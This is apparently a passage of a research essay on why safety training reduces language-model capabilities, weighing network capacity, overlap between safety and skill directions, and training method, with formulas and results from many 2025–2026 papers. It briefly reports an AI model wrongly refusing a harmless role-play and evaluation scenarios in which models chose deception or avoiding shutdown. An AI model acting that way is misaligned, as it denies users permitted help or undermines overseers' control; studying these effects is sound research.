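*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measured how much information other tasks require by looking for the shortest program that adapts a pre-trained model to each one, counting any examples or adapter weights the program needs. A program of 3,992 bits, about 500 bytes, raised Olmo 3 7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. A 4,358-bit program brought the 32-billion-parameter version to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

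The best results took far more bits. On a test of following precise instructions, the models needed slightly over 10 million bits to reach their top scores. All of these lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist, and none of the tasks involved safety. But they suggest that a polished version of a behaviour can take thousands of times more bits than a basic one. Even 10 million bits is 0.07% of the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter.

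### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the size of the update much lower. Even a rank-1 adapter needs thousands of parameters for each matrix, so they designed a smaller one, TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix W and describe its strongest directions. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, and every layer can share the same ones. So the update can do little more than strengthen or weaken combinations of directions that each layer already uses.

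Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. With 120 parameters, the score reached 95%. SFT reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The suggested reason is that SFT also trains the model on irrelevant details of each example's wording, whereas a reward isolates what matters.

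The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere cites another study's score of 88.2% for the untrained model, which would make the gain less than 4 points. Results on a wider set of tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 raised it to 53.2%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

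Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute number and not just as a share of the network, to reach 95% of their performance with full fine-tuning. If refusals follow the same pattern, a larger model has more room for them and also needs less. Larger models might then lose less in safety training because a smaller update is enough to change their behaviour, whether or not the smaller models were full.

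Morris and colleagues accept that 26 bytes are too few to teach a model mathematics. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. The Qwen model had also been through instruction tuning before the experiment began. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pre-training included similar problems. So 13 parameters were enough to draw out a skill, but the number needed depends heavily on what a particular model has already learned.

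This objection doesn't weaken the little-room explanation for plain refusals, because that explanation is that safety training draws out existing abilities. The objection would matter for a kind of harm that the model cannot yet recognise. Training would then have to teach the model to recognise the harm as well as to refuse, and the 13-parameter result doesn't show how much room that would take.

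A behaviour that can be stored in a few parameters may still be hard to learn by training so few. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) found that reinforcement learning often gives poor results when it can train only a tiny number of parameters. It therefore trained a larger model without that limit and used it to teach a TinyLoRA version, whose final update fits in a few kilobytes. Developers who train every weight may be using far more of the network than the finished behaviour requires.

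### Fine distinctions and resistance to attack

Refusing a plain request for help with a crime is a small part of what developers want from safety training. They also want the model to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, and to refuse harmful requests even when they are disguised. Each of these may take more than a single connection.

When Joad and colleagues strengthened any one of their 11 refusal directions, the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. A single direction can therefore set how readily a model refuses, but the features that feed into it must determine which requests to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that these features vary more from one type of harm to another than the refusal direction does. So a detailed safety policy may need many connections, some of them to distinctions the model didn't learn in pre-training.

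The narrowest refusal mechanism in these studies belongs to a model that doesn't refuse much. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusals in Olmo 3 depended mainly on a simple signal of harm and ignored most of the moral content the model represents. But Olmo 3 refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent. A Llama model refused nine out of ten, and its refusals drew on much broader moral content. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that better refusals need more dimensions, but it is a reason not to treat Olmo 3's mechanism as typical.

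Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusals might be harder to remove if they drew on more of what a model represents, but leaves open how much room this would take up. *HARC* increased resistance to attack while working with only two directions, which is some evidence that the amount need not be large.

Suppose, pessimistically, that good judgement and resistance to attack require 100 times as much information as memorising the 4,000 refusals, or 160 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 1% of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model and 80% of the capacity of a 100-million-parameter model. The little-room argument therefore holds for a large model even if the estimate is far too low, but for a small model it holds only if the safety behaviour is simple.

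## The case that the cost depends on how far safety and skills overlap

Safety training may damage other skills if it changes features and weights they also use, even when refusals themselves need almost no capacity. Overlap would then put a skill at risk even in a half-empty network, and a full network would not endanger skills that share nothing with safety. This fits the experiment in which learning about invented places did far more harm when their names resembled real ones. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between the model's representations of new and old names. But that experiment taught facts about places, and refusing is a behavior, so the overlap explanation needs separate evidence from safety training.

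### How a layer holds more features than it has dimensions

A layer of width d can hold more than d features only if their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn this arrangement, called superposition, when features are sparse (each active on only a few inputs). In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and spaced their directions like the corners of a regular pentagon. The pattern was much the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

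Storing features in overlapping directions causes cross-talk. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activations point along its direction. In the pentagon, the cosine is 0.31 between neighbouring directions and −0.81 between the others. So when one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours appear active with strength 0.31 and the remaining two with strength −0.81. The network can set negative readings to zero, and it can remove small positive ones by subtracting a constant, which also weakens real signals. This works only while few features are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which three features spaced evenly around a circle cancel out completely when all three are equally active, so later layers receive the same input as if none were active.

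Wide layers make this much easier. The number of directions that overlap by no more than some small fixed amount grows exponentially with the width. But once features outnumber dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. For N features in a layer of width d, Shi and colleagues give the minimum:

sum of squared cosines over all pairs ≥ N(N − d)/d

The sum counts each pair twice. For the pentagon, the minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, which that arrangement achieves exactly. With many more features than dimensions, the minimum average squared cosine per pair is close to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a typical cosine is then about 1/64, or 0.016.

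Because of these overlaps, a change to one feature also affects others. If training pushes the activations one unit along the safety direction, the reading of a feature whose cosine with that direction is 0.016 shifts by 0.016. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) describes this interference as a possible route to forgetting.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) treats crowded features as competitors for limited capacity. We can work out how much a new feature would take from the others. When all directions have length 1, each feature's share of the layer is

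share = 1/(1 + the sum of its squared cosines with the other features)

A feature at right angles to all the others has a share of 1, and each feature in the pentagon has a share of 2/5. The shares can't add up to more than d. If a layer is at that limit and safety training adds a feature with a share of 1, the existing features' shares must fall by at least 1 in total. This is displacement in the sense of crowded features, but in a layer 4,096 numbers wide it can be as little as 0.024% of their previous total. As Shi and colleagues point out, the share describes only geometry, so it doesn't show how accurately the network reads a feature or whether it uses the feature.

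So crowding forces only a slight loss, but it also means safety training can disturb many neighbouring features. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, since Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

### A formula for the alignment tax

In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) expresses overlap as a formula. In a given layer, v is the safety direction, such as the direction that controls refusals. Each skill has a direction c, along which a small change to the activations improves that skill fastest. These skill directions span the capability subspace. Safety training shifts the activations by δ, whose length cannot exceed a budget B, which stands in for the KL penalty. The safety gain is the component of δ along v, and the change in each skill is the component of δ along that skill's c.

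Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace:

τ = ‖P_C v‖²

The rate is 0 if safety is at right angles to every skill, and 1 if the safety direction lies entirely within the capability subspace. With a single skill at an angle α to safety, τ is cos² α, and the largest possible safety gain for a given change in the skill is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

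Here ΔS is the safety gain and ΔC is the change in the skill. The formula follows from splitting the shift into two parts. The part along the skill direction has length ΔC, and each unit of it adds cos α to safety. By Pythagoras, the part at right angles to the skill direction can have length up to √(B² − ΔC²), and each unit of it adds sin α to safety.

If a developer insists on no change in the skill, ΔC is 0 and the safety gain is B sin α. For any number of skills, the cost-free gain is

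B√(1 − τ)

At an angle of 60 degrees, for example, τ is 0.25, and the developer can get a safety gain of 0.87B, or 87% of the largest possible gain, without losing any of the skill. A budget 15% larger would recover the rest, at least while the formula still holds. So on this theory, overlap makes safety training less efficient, but it forces a loss of skill only if τ is 1 or the budget is too small.

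### A fixed part and a crowding part

Young gives two reasons why a skill might overlap with safety. The first is that both draw on the same knowledge. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a model of what the reader believes, and advanced chemistry includes knowledge of dangerous compounds. This overlap comes from the data and remains however wide the network is. The second is that the layer is crowded, so the two overlap even though they are unrelated.

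To estimate the crowding part, Young treats the directions of unrelated skills as random. The squares of the d coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1. If the direction is random, no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. We can choose the axes so that one of them is the safety direction, which means that the squared overlap between safety and a random skill averages 1/d. For m′ unrelated skills the total averages m′/d, and so

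τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

where τ₀ is the fixed part that comes from shared knowledge. If τ₀ is zero, the numbers work out as follows:

| Unrelated skills (m′) | Width (d) | Crowding part (m′/d) | Cost-free safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 512 | 0.195 | 90% of B |
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.024 | 99% of B |
| 800 | 4,096 | 0.195 | 90% of B |

With 100 skills at both widths, crowding does almost no harm in the wider network. But if the number of skills grows in proportion to the width, from 100 to 800, the extra width doesn't help. If the number grows more slowly than the width, the harm still shrinks, but by less. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth, because there is no agreed way to count a model's skills.

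Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't settle it, because a test of a single skill would tend to show a smaller loss in the wider model even if the total squared overlap between safety and all the model's skills stayed at 0.195. The average squared overlap with any one unrelated skill would still fall from 1/512 to 1/4,096.

The assumption of random directions is also doubtful. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the most important features were nearly at right angles and the less important ones overlapped more. If language models arrange their features this way, crowding would mainly affect rare skills rather than common ones.

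### Weaknesses of the theory

Young makes several testable predictions, which nobody appears to have checked yet. The tax on arithmetic and translation should shrink as networks get wider, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry should level off above zero. Within one model, the skills with the highest tax rates should decline most. Young also shows that the theory is consistent with earlier results, including those on low-rank adapters and on averaging a model's weights from before and after training. He doesn't count these results as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable angle could fit them.

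A more serious problem is that squaring the projection removes its sign. Suppose training pushes the activations a distance B along the safety direction. A skill at 60 degrees to safety then improves by 0.5B, and a skill at 120 degrees gets worse by 0.5B, yet both have a tax rate of 0.25. Young says that at a rate of 1, any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but the frontier formula gives ΔS = ΔC when the angle is zero, so safety and the skill rise together. They trade off one for one only when they point in opposite directions. Young does derive a condition under which improving a skill also helps safety, but the prediction that a skill will decline in proportion to its tax rate ignores the sign. A high rate shows that safety training may have a large effect on a skill, but we need the unsquared cosine to know whether the skill will improve or decline.

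Squaring also makes overlaps look small. A tax rate of 0.01 corresponds to a cosine of 0.1, so the same push would change the skill by 10% of B.

Young hopes that developers can measure the safety direction before safety training and predict which skills the training will weaken. But Reblitz-Richardson found only a weak precursor of the refusal direction in Olmo 3 at that stage. A tax rate calculated from that precursor could be badly wrong.

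Young acknowledges other limits. The theory assumes that safety and skills correspond to straight directions, and that training changes the model only slightly. A large change may rotate the directions. The theory describes average behaviour, so it doesn't cover how well a model resists determined attacks. Finer judgements, such as whether a chemistry question is for homework or for planning harm, may need several safety directions.

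### Steering updates away from skills

A better test of the overlap explanation is to remove the overlap during training and see whether the skills survive. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with reinforcement learning. They first run general text through the model and record the activations that enter each weight matrix W. Call these activations K. If the update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

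(W + Δ)K = WK

and the matrix gives exactly the same outputs as before on that text. The method enforces this by projecting every safety gradient onto the directions that K doesn't use, known as its null space. In practice general text uses nearly every direction a little, so Niu and colleagues treat a direction as free if the text's activity along it falls below a small threshold.

They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 11,000 safety examples, and built K from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen. None of Qwen's scores on seven general tests fell by more than 0.04 points. Llama lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and less than one point on each of the others. Young attributes the method's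 remaining losses to mathematics and coding, but the largest loss here was in following instructions.

Ordinary DPO on safety labels lowered the same Llama model's score on the mathematics test GSM8K by nearly 13 points. The null-space version raised the score by a point and resisted harmful requests at least as well on six of seven safety tests. So the model could learn to refuse without losing the 13 points, and a lack of capacity cannot explain the loss. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because DPO and reinforcement learning differ in other ways.

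In a closer comparison, Niu and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm three ways. Without any constraint, the model became safe but lost a good deal of general ability. With a KL penalty, it kept its abilities but was much less safe. With the projection, it did well on both. Their plots suggest that the projection let the weights move further than either alternative, so the direction of an update seems to matter more than its size.

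Niu and colleagues protected more skills by increasing the general sample from 500 to 2,000 examples. General scores rose, but safety got worse because fewer free directions remained. B√(1 − τ) implies this result, since a larger capability subspace raises τ. The seven general tests measure much the same skills as the protected sample, so they can't rule out damage to others, such as translation. A developer who tried to protect everything a model can do might leave little room for safety.

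The projection method of Sun and colleagues finds the directions to avoid from gradients on general examples instead of from activations. Their main version uses only two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each estimated from a couple of hundred examples. They tested it on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. These are the results for SFT, where a higher score on StrongReject means safer answers to harmful requests:

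| Model | Training | StrongReject | Following instructions (IFEval) | Factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Before safety training | 38.4 | 22.6 | 0.7 |
| | Ordinary SFT | 86.5 | 17.2 | 0.1 |
| | SFT with projection | 85.4 | 23.8 | 0.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| | Ordinary SFT | 90.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 |
| | SFT with projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 3.6 |

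The smaller model provides the stronger evidence. It learned to handle harmful requests almost as well as it did under ordinary SFT, and its instruction-following ended slightly above where it began. So even at half a billion parameters, most of the measured loss came from interference. The SimpleQA scores are too low throughout to add much.

Projection didn't fully preserve every skill. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 after SFT followed by DPO, and to 57.7 with the projection. On AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, Qwen 7B lost about eight points under SFT with or without the projection. Perhaps neither of the two protected directions covered that skill. The choice of direction matters, since in the DPO experiments protecting truthfulness alone restored most of the lost factual accuracy, while protecting helpfulness alone restored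 little of it.

It is surprising that removing two directions makes any difference, because a model with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions. If safety updates pointed in random directions, removing two would have no visible effect. Safety and skills must therefore overlap far more than they would by chance, at least in the space of weight changes, and crowding between unrelated features is unlikely to be the full explanation.

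A cruder way to avoid overlap is to freeze part of the network. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts, then checked its accuracy on other facts it already knew. That accuracy was 78% when they trained every layer and 93% when they trained only the attention layers. The attention-only model still learned the question-and-answer format, but almost none of the new facts. If refusing is more like a format than a fact, the same method might work for safety, though this experiment didn't include refusals.

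### Evidence that safety has no space of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that anyone can separate safety from skills in this way. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They identified the main directions in which safety or alignment training had moved each model's weights. They then trained the models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

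The safety directions carried more of the improvement in mathematics than random directions did, as well as more of the harmfulness, which suggests that they are not specific to safety. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of mathematical and harmful data and removed these directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. They conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that defences based on separate subspaces face fundamental limits.

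This is good evidence against a region used only for safety, but the projection methods require only that some useful part of the safety update lie outside the directions that the protected skills use. Partial overlap is consistent with both sets of results. It would also explain why projection slightly reduces safety in some tests, since some of what it removes would have improved safety.

### The curvature objection

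Another worry is that directions that start at right angles may not stay that way. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study what happens when someone fine-tunes an already safe model on harmless material. For example, full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised the harmfulness score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, but raised that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only from 1.11 to 1.38.

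Their explanation is that training follows a curve. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

where g is the initial gradient of the new task and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term may avoid the directions on which safety depends while the second bends into them. The drift into those directions then grows with t². The harm grows with the square of the drift, and so with t⁴. In this early phase, doubling the training time would multiply the drift by 4 and the harm by 16.

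The mathematics depends on the assumption that the curvature bends towards the sensitive directions, which Springer and colleagues did not measure because the calculation takes too much compute. They did not test the fourth-power law either. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. They also found that a simple overlap score mostly distinguished dangerous from benign training data in full fine-tuning, but did not clearly do so with low-rank adapters.

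The study also concerns the loss of safety during later training, not the loss of skills during safety training. The same argument could apply in reverse, with refusals as the new task and mathematics as the skill at risk, but someone would have to show that safety training curves towards skills. In the nearest evidence, Sun and colleagues varied how often they re-estimated the protected directions during DPO. With directions fixed at the start, SimpleQA accuracy fell from 3.3% to 1.5%, no better than with no protection. Re-estimating them every ten steps kept accuracy at 2.9%, and every five steps at 3.4%. But the fixed directions did best on MMLU, a broader knowledge test, so they don't become outdated for every skill.

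Springer and colleagues count null-space projection among the defences that address only the starting point, which seems too strong a claim about the method of Niu and colleagues. If every step satisfies ΔK = 0, so does the sum of all the steps, however long or curved the path. The outputs on the protected text then stay the same at every layer, apart from small changes through directions that the text uses only slightly. Curvature could still harm skills that the sample misses, but it is no reason to think that a network must lose the skills its developers have protected.

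## The case that the cost comes from how the model is trained

Several of the experiments above avoided most of the forgetting by changing the training while keeping the network the same size. According to the training-method explanation, this should work generally, because what a model loses depends on how far training moves it from its starting point, and some methods move it much further than the new behaviour requires. If that is right, how full the network is matters little.

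### The same new skill at different prices

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the most developed version of this argument in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of versions on the same prompts, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning, while varying settings such as the learning rate. The reinforcement learning used a reward based only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct answers written by stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

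The study measured forgetting on six tests unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, programming and following instructions. A version that learns more may also forget more, so the study compared versions with equal accuracy on the new task. The reinforcement learning versions improved at the new task with almost no loss on the old tests. The supervised fine-tuning versions reached the same accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters showed the same gap when it learned to pick up a can.

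Since reinforcement learning taught the same skill at almost no cost, most of the loss under SFT was avoidable and cannot have been displacement.

SFT also trained the model to imitate the style and reasoning of DeepSeek R1, so the two methods may not have taught the same amount. A defender of the full-network explanation could object that this extra material took up room. That is possible, but the developer chose to add it, so it doesn't show that the skill itself needed the room.

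### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method they used. The best was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the tuned model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ π₀(y|x) · log[ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

This is the formula for the RLHF leash with the two models swapped.

Training language models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers built a toy version. They first trained a three-layer network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so the network could be right in many different ways. They measured forgetting as the fall in its accuracy on clothing.

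Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL for about 500 runs per method and found that it followed a single curve, which explained 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96). The size of the weight changes explained much less, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this weaker fit to noisy measurements, but other causes could also explain part of the remaining 29%.

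This result is surprising because the KL covers only prompts from the new task, yet it predicts how much the network forgets about clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why, and they list "implicit capacity limits" among the possible reasons. Their law is therefore an alternative to the full-network explanation only if something other than a lack of capacity causes forgetting when the KL is large.

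A correlation could also arise because SFT and reinforcement learning differ in some other way, so the researchers worked out the ideal labels for SFT in the toy task. For each image, they took the original network's guesses, removed the wrong ones and kept the others in the same proportions. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's results on both tasks. So the damage from SFT came from the answers it taught, not from imitation itself. The researchers ran the oracle test only on the toy network, because nobody can list every acceptable answer to a question in ordinary language.

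These experiments also weaken the idea that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes fewer weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse, so 16-bit rounding had caused the sparsity.

In an appendix, they repeated the SFT experiment on chemistry with Qwen models of 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general skills, but at every size high accuracy in chemistry came with the same trade-off, a substantial loss of ability elsewhere. If the loss happened because the network was full, the larger models should have lost less, provided that all three saw similar pre-training data. The result is useful evidence against the full-network explanation, though it comes from one task and one training method.

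### Why a model's own answers keep the change small

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of good answers that the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can train the model to give an answer it would otherwise almost never give, even when it already had other good answers.

For example, suppose a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and otherwise refuses in one of three wordings. The table uses the formula for the KL penalty in RLHF to compare ideal reinforcement learning, which rewards any refusal, with SFT on the rarest wording.

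| | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT on wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses in wording A | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses in wording B | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Refuses in wording C | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

Both models now refuse every time, but SFT has moved the model twice as far. In general, if the original model gives acceptable answers with probability p, the smallest KL that makes every answer acceptable is

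−log p

Here p is 0.1, so the minimum KL is 2.30. The model reaches this minimum only if it keeps the acceptable answers in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest solution, but only under idealised conditions that real neural networks don't meet.

They also tested whether learning from the model's own answers is the cause, since reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in pushing the model away from wrong answers as well as towards right ones. On the chemistry task, they added one method that trains a model only on its own correct answers and another that uses both right and wrong answers from outside sources. The first behaved like reinforcement learning and the second like SFT, so the source of the answers made the difference.

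### From chemistry to refusals

None of these tasks was safety training, and there is reason to expect that training a model to refuse would degrade its other capabilities more. The minimum KL depends on how often the model already behaves as the developer wants. It is 0.69 nats if the model already refuses half of the harmful requests, and 4.61 nats if it refuses 1%.

The KL in the forgetting law also depends strongly on how consistently the model refuses after training. For a model that starts with a 10% refusal rate, raising the rate to 99% gives a KL of 3.8, and raising it to 99.9% gives 5.9. If the law held at these extremes, each of the last few refusals would cause more forgetting than any earlier one. *RL's Razor* does not test this.

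Reinforcement learning for safety does in fact cause forgetting, and Niu and colleagues describe this as a frequent problem.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) show how the losses build up during training. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

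The model forgot even though it learned from its own answers throughout, so learning from its own answers doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. A likely reason is that each round trains the model on the best of 32 answers, which it produces only about once in 32 attempts, and starts where the last round stopped. Over ten rounds, this can add up to a large change. This fits the KL explanation, although Lin and colleagues did not test KL as a predictor.

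### Averaging the old and new weights

Lin and colleagues tried many ways to reduce the loss, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training low-rank adapters and strengthening the KL penalty. All of them preserved more skill but also lowered the reward. The best trade-off generally came from a method that requires no further training. It mixes the weights from before RLHF, θ₀, with those from after it, θ:

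θ_mixed = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

They recommend an α of 0.2, which by this formula puts 80% of the weight on the original model. They report no loss of alignment performance at that setting. Averaging also did better than mixing pre-training data into RLHF on two of the three groups of tests.

When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the general skills improved. The averaged model has as many weights as the fully tuned one, so the fully tuned model can't have been at a limit where improving either the reward or the general skills required worsening the other.

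They found the same pattern in Zephyr-7B-β, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had tuned with DPO. Here they used a different mixture for each part of the network:

| Test | Tuned model | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers preferred to GPT-4's | 8.10% | 9.32% |
| Reading comprehension | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common sense | 66.34 | 66.55 |
| French-to-English translation | 36.55 | 37.23 |

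The gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not remove the whole alignment tax. The larger gap in this evidence is that neither measure isolates refusals. The test of preferred answers measures helpfulness, and the reward for OpenLLaMA combined helpfulness with harmlessness. Moving a model's weights back towards a version that refused less might well weaken its refusals, so a developer would have to test this separately.

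### Choosing the data

The choice of training examples also affects how much general capability the model loses. Kim and colleagues sorted pairs of preferred and rejected answers into groups and trained the same model on each group with DPO. One of their measures for sorting was how strongly the original model already favoured one answer over the other. When it had little preference, training lowered its average score on general tests by only 0.08 points. Training on the next three groups, where its preference was steadily stronger, lowered the score by 0.37, 0.52 and 0.84 points. Alignment improved by 3.33 points with both the first and the fourth group, although the drop on general tests was about ten times as large with the fourth.

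Kim and colleagues' explanation is that training can change the model more than what it learns justifies. This happens when the model strongly favours the rejected answer, because training has to overturn that preference. It also happens when the model already strongly favours the preferred answer, because training still changes the weights while teaching it almost nothing.

Forgetting was also lowest when the two answers in each pair were close in length. A large difference lets length dominate the training signal. This could be a particular problem for safety data, since a refusal may be two sentences long while the harmful answer fills a page.

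Their third measure was how many words the preference data shared with general training data. If a simple version of the overlap explanation were right, preference data that shared more words would cause more forgetting. But the losses showed no consistent pattern. Starting with the least similar group, they were 0.95, 1.43, 0.73 and 0.84 points. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure of overlap inside a network, so this result counts only slightly against that explanation.

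When Meta developed its Llama 2 chat models, it tested the effect of varying the amount of safety data. It trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data rose, responses to dangerous prompts became much safer, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant. Meta suggested that helpfulness held steady because the model already had enough helpfulness data.

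The result shows that a developer can add a lot of safety data without an obvious loss of helpfulness, as long as the other training continues alongside it. It is weaker evidence about capacity. At the earlier estimate of 400 bits per refusal, the whole set would take up 40 million bits, or 0.3% of what a 7-billion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter, so even a full network would have lost too little for this test to detect. The test also relied on a reward model's helpfulness scores, so it didn't measure translation or mathematics.

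A constant average can hide individual failures too. In one prompt, Meta asked the models to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The version trained on all the safety data declined on the grounds that such opinions were inappropriate in a professional setting. Its response scored 0.04 for helpfulness, compared with 0.81 for the version trained on half the data. Wrong refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

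### Teaching the behaviour before the skills are complete

Safety training can displace existing capabilities only if the model learns those capabilities first. *Alignment Pretraining* tests a different order, in which examples of good behavior are part of pre-training. The researchers pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations for about 1% of the text. They asked the models to choose between two actions in scenarios about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown. A model with ordinary pre-training chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. On scenarios from sources that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

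The difference persisted after both models went through identical SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the two models then chose the bad action 34% and 9% of the time. In terms of KL, a model that already tends to behave well starts with a larger p, so later training has less to change. But these scenarios concern an AI's own conduct, and nobody has yet shown that early training also reduces how much later training must change a model to make it refuse requests.

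When a network learns safety and skills together, there is no finished set of skills for a later update to damage. A shortage of capacity would still show up, as it did in the tiny networks trained on English and Spanish together. Introducing safety early in training therefore helps separate the effect of training order from the effect of capacity.

The models with added documents did score slightly lower on general tests:

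| When the model saw the documents | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|
| Never | 49% |
| Throughout pre-training | 45% |
| Only in roughly the last 9% of training | 47% |
| Only in an extra stage at the end | 47% |

These losses need not come from limited capacity. Memorising the 5.5 billion tokens of documents that the second model saw would take about 80% of its capacity at 2 bits per token, but it had no need to memorise them, because they were thousands of variations on each of 2,671 scenarios. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary pre-training text had been tuned to raise scores on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower them. Some of the difference may also be chance, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

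The late versions were trained on about a tenth as many synthetic documents as the second model and gained most of the benefit. Developers could therefore add the behaviour to an existing pre-trained model, although the model would then again learn most of its skills before the behaviour.

### Could a full network need a larger change?

Defenders of the full-network explanation can accept that forgetting tracks KL divergence and still argue that capacity matters, because the smallest change that produces reliable refusals may be larger in a full network.

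The formula −log p does not rule this out, even though it depends only on how often the model already gives acceptable answers and so gives the same minimum KL for any two networks that refuse equally often, however full they are. The formula assumes that the network can produce the ideal mixture of answers. A full network may have no weights that produce this mixture, so training would have to end at a more distant solution. The proof in *RL's Razor* allows for this, since it compares only solutions that the network can represent. A full network might also make the ideal change on harmful requests but suffer more damage elsewhere, so that the same KL causes more forgetting.

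The Qwen comparison is some evidence against both possibilities, because the trade-off did not improve with model size. But Shenfeld and colleagues didn't measure how full those models were, and the larger ones may have used their extra capacity to store more knowledge.

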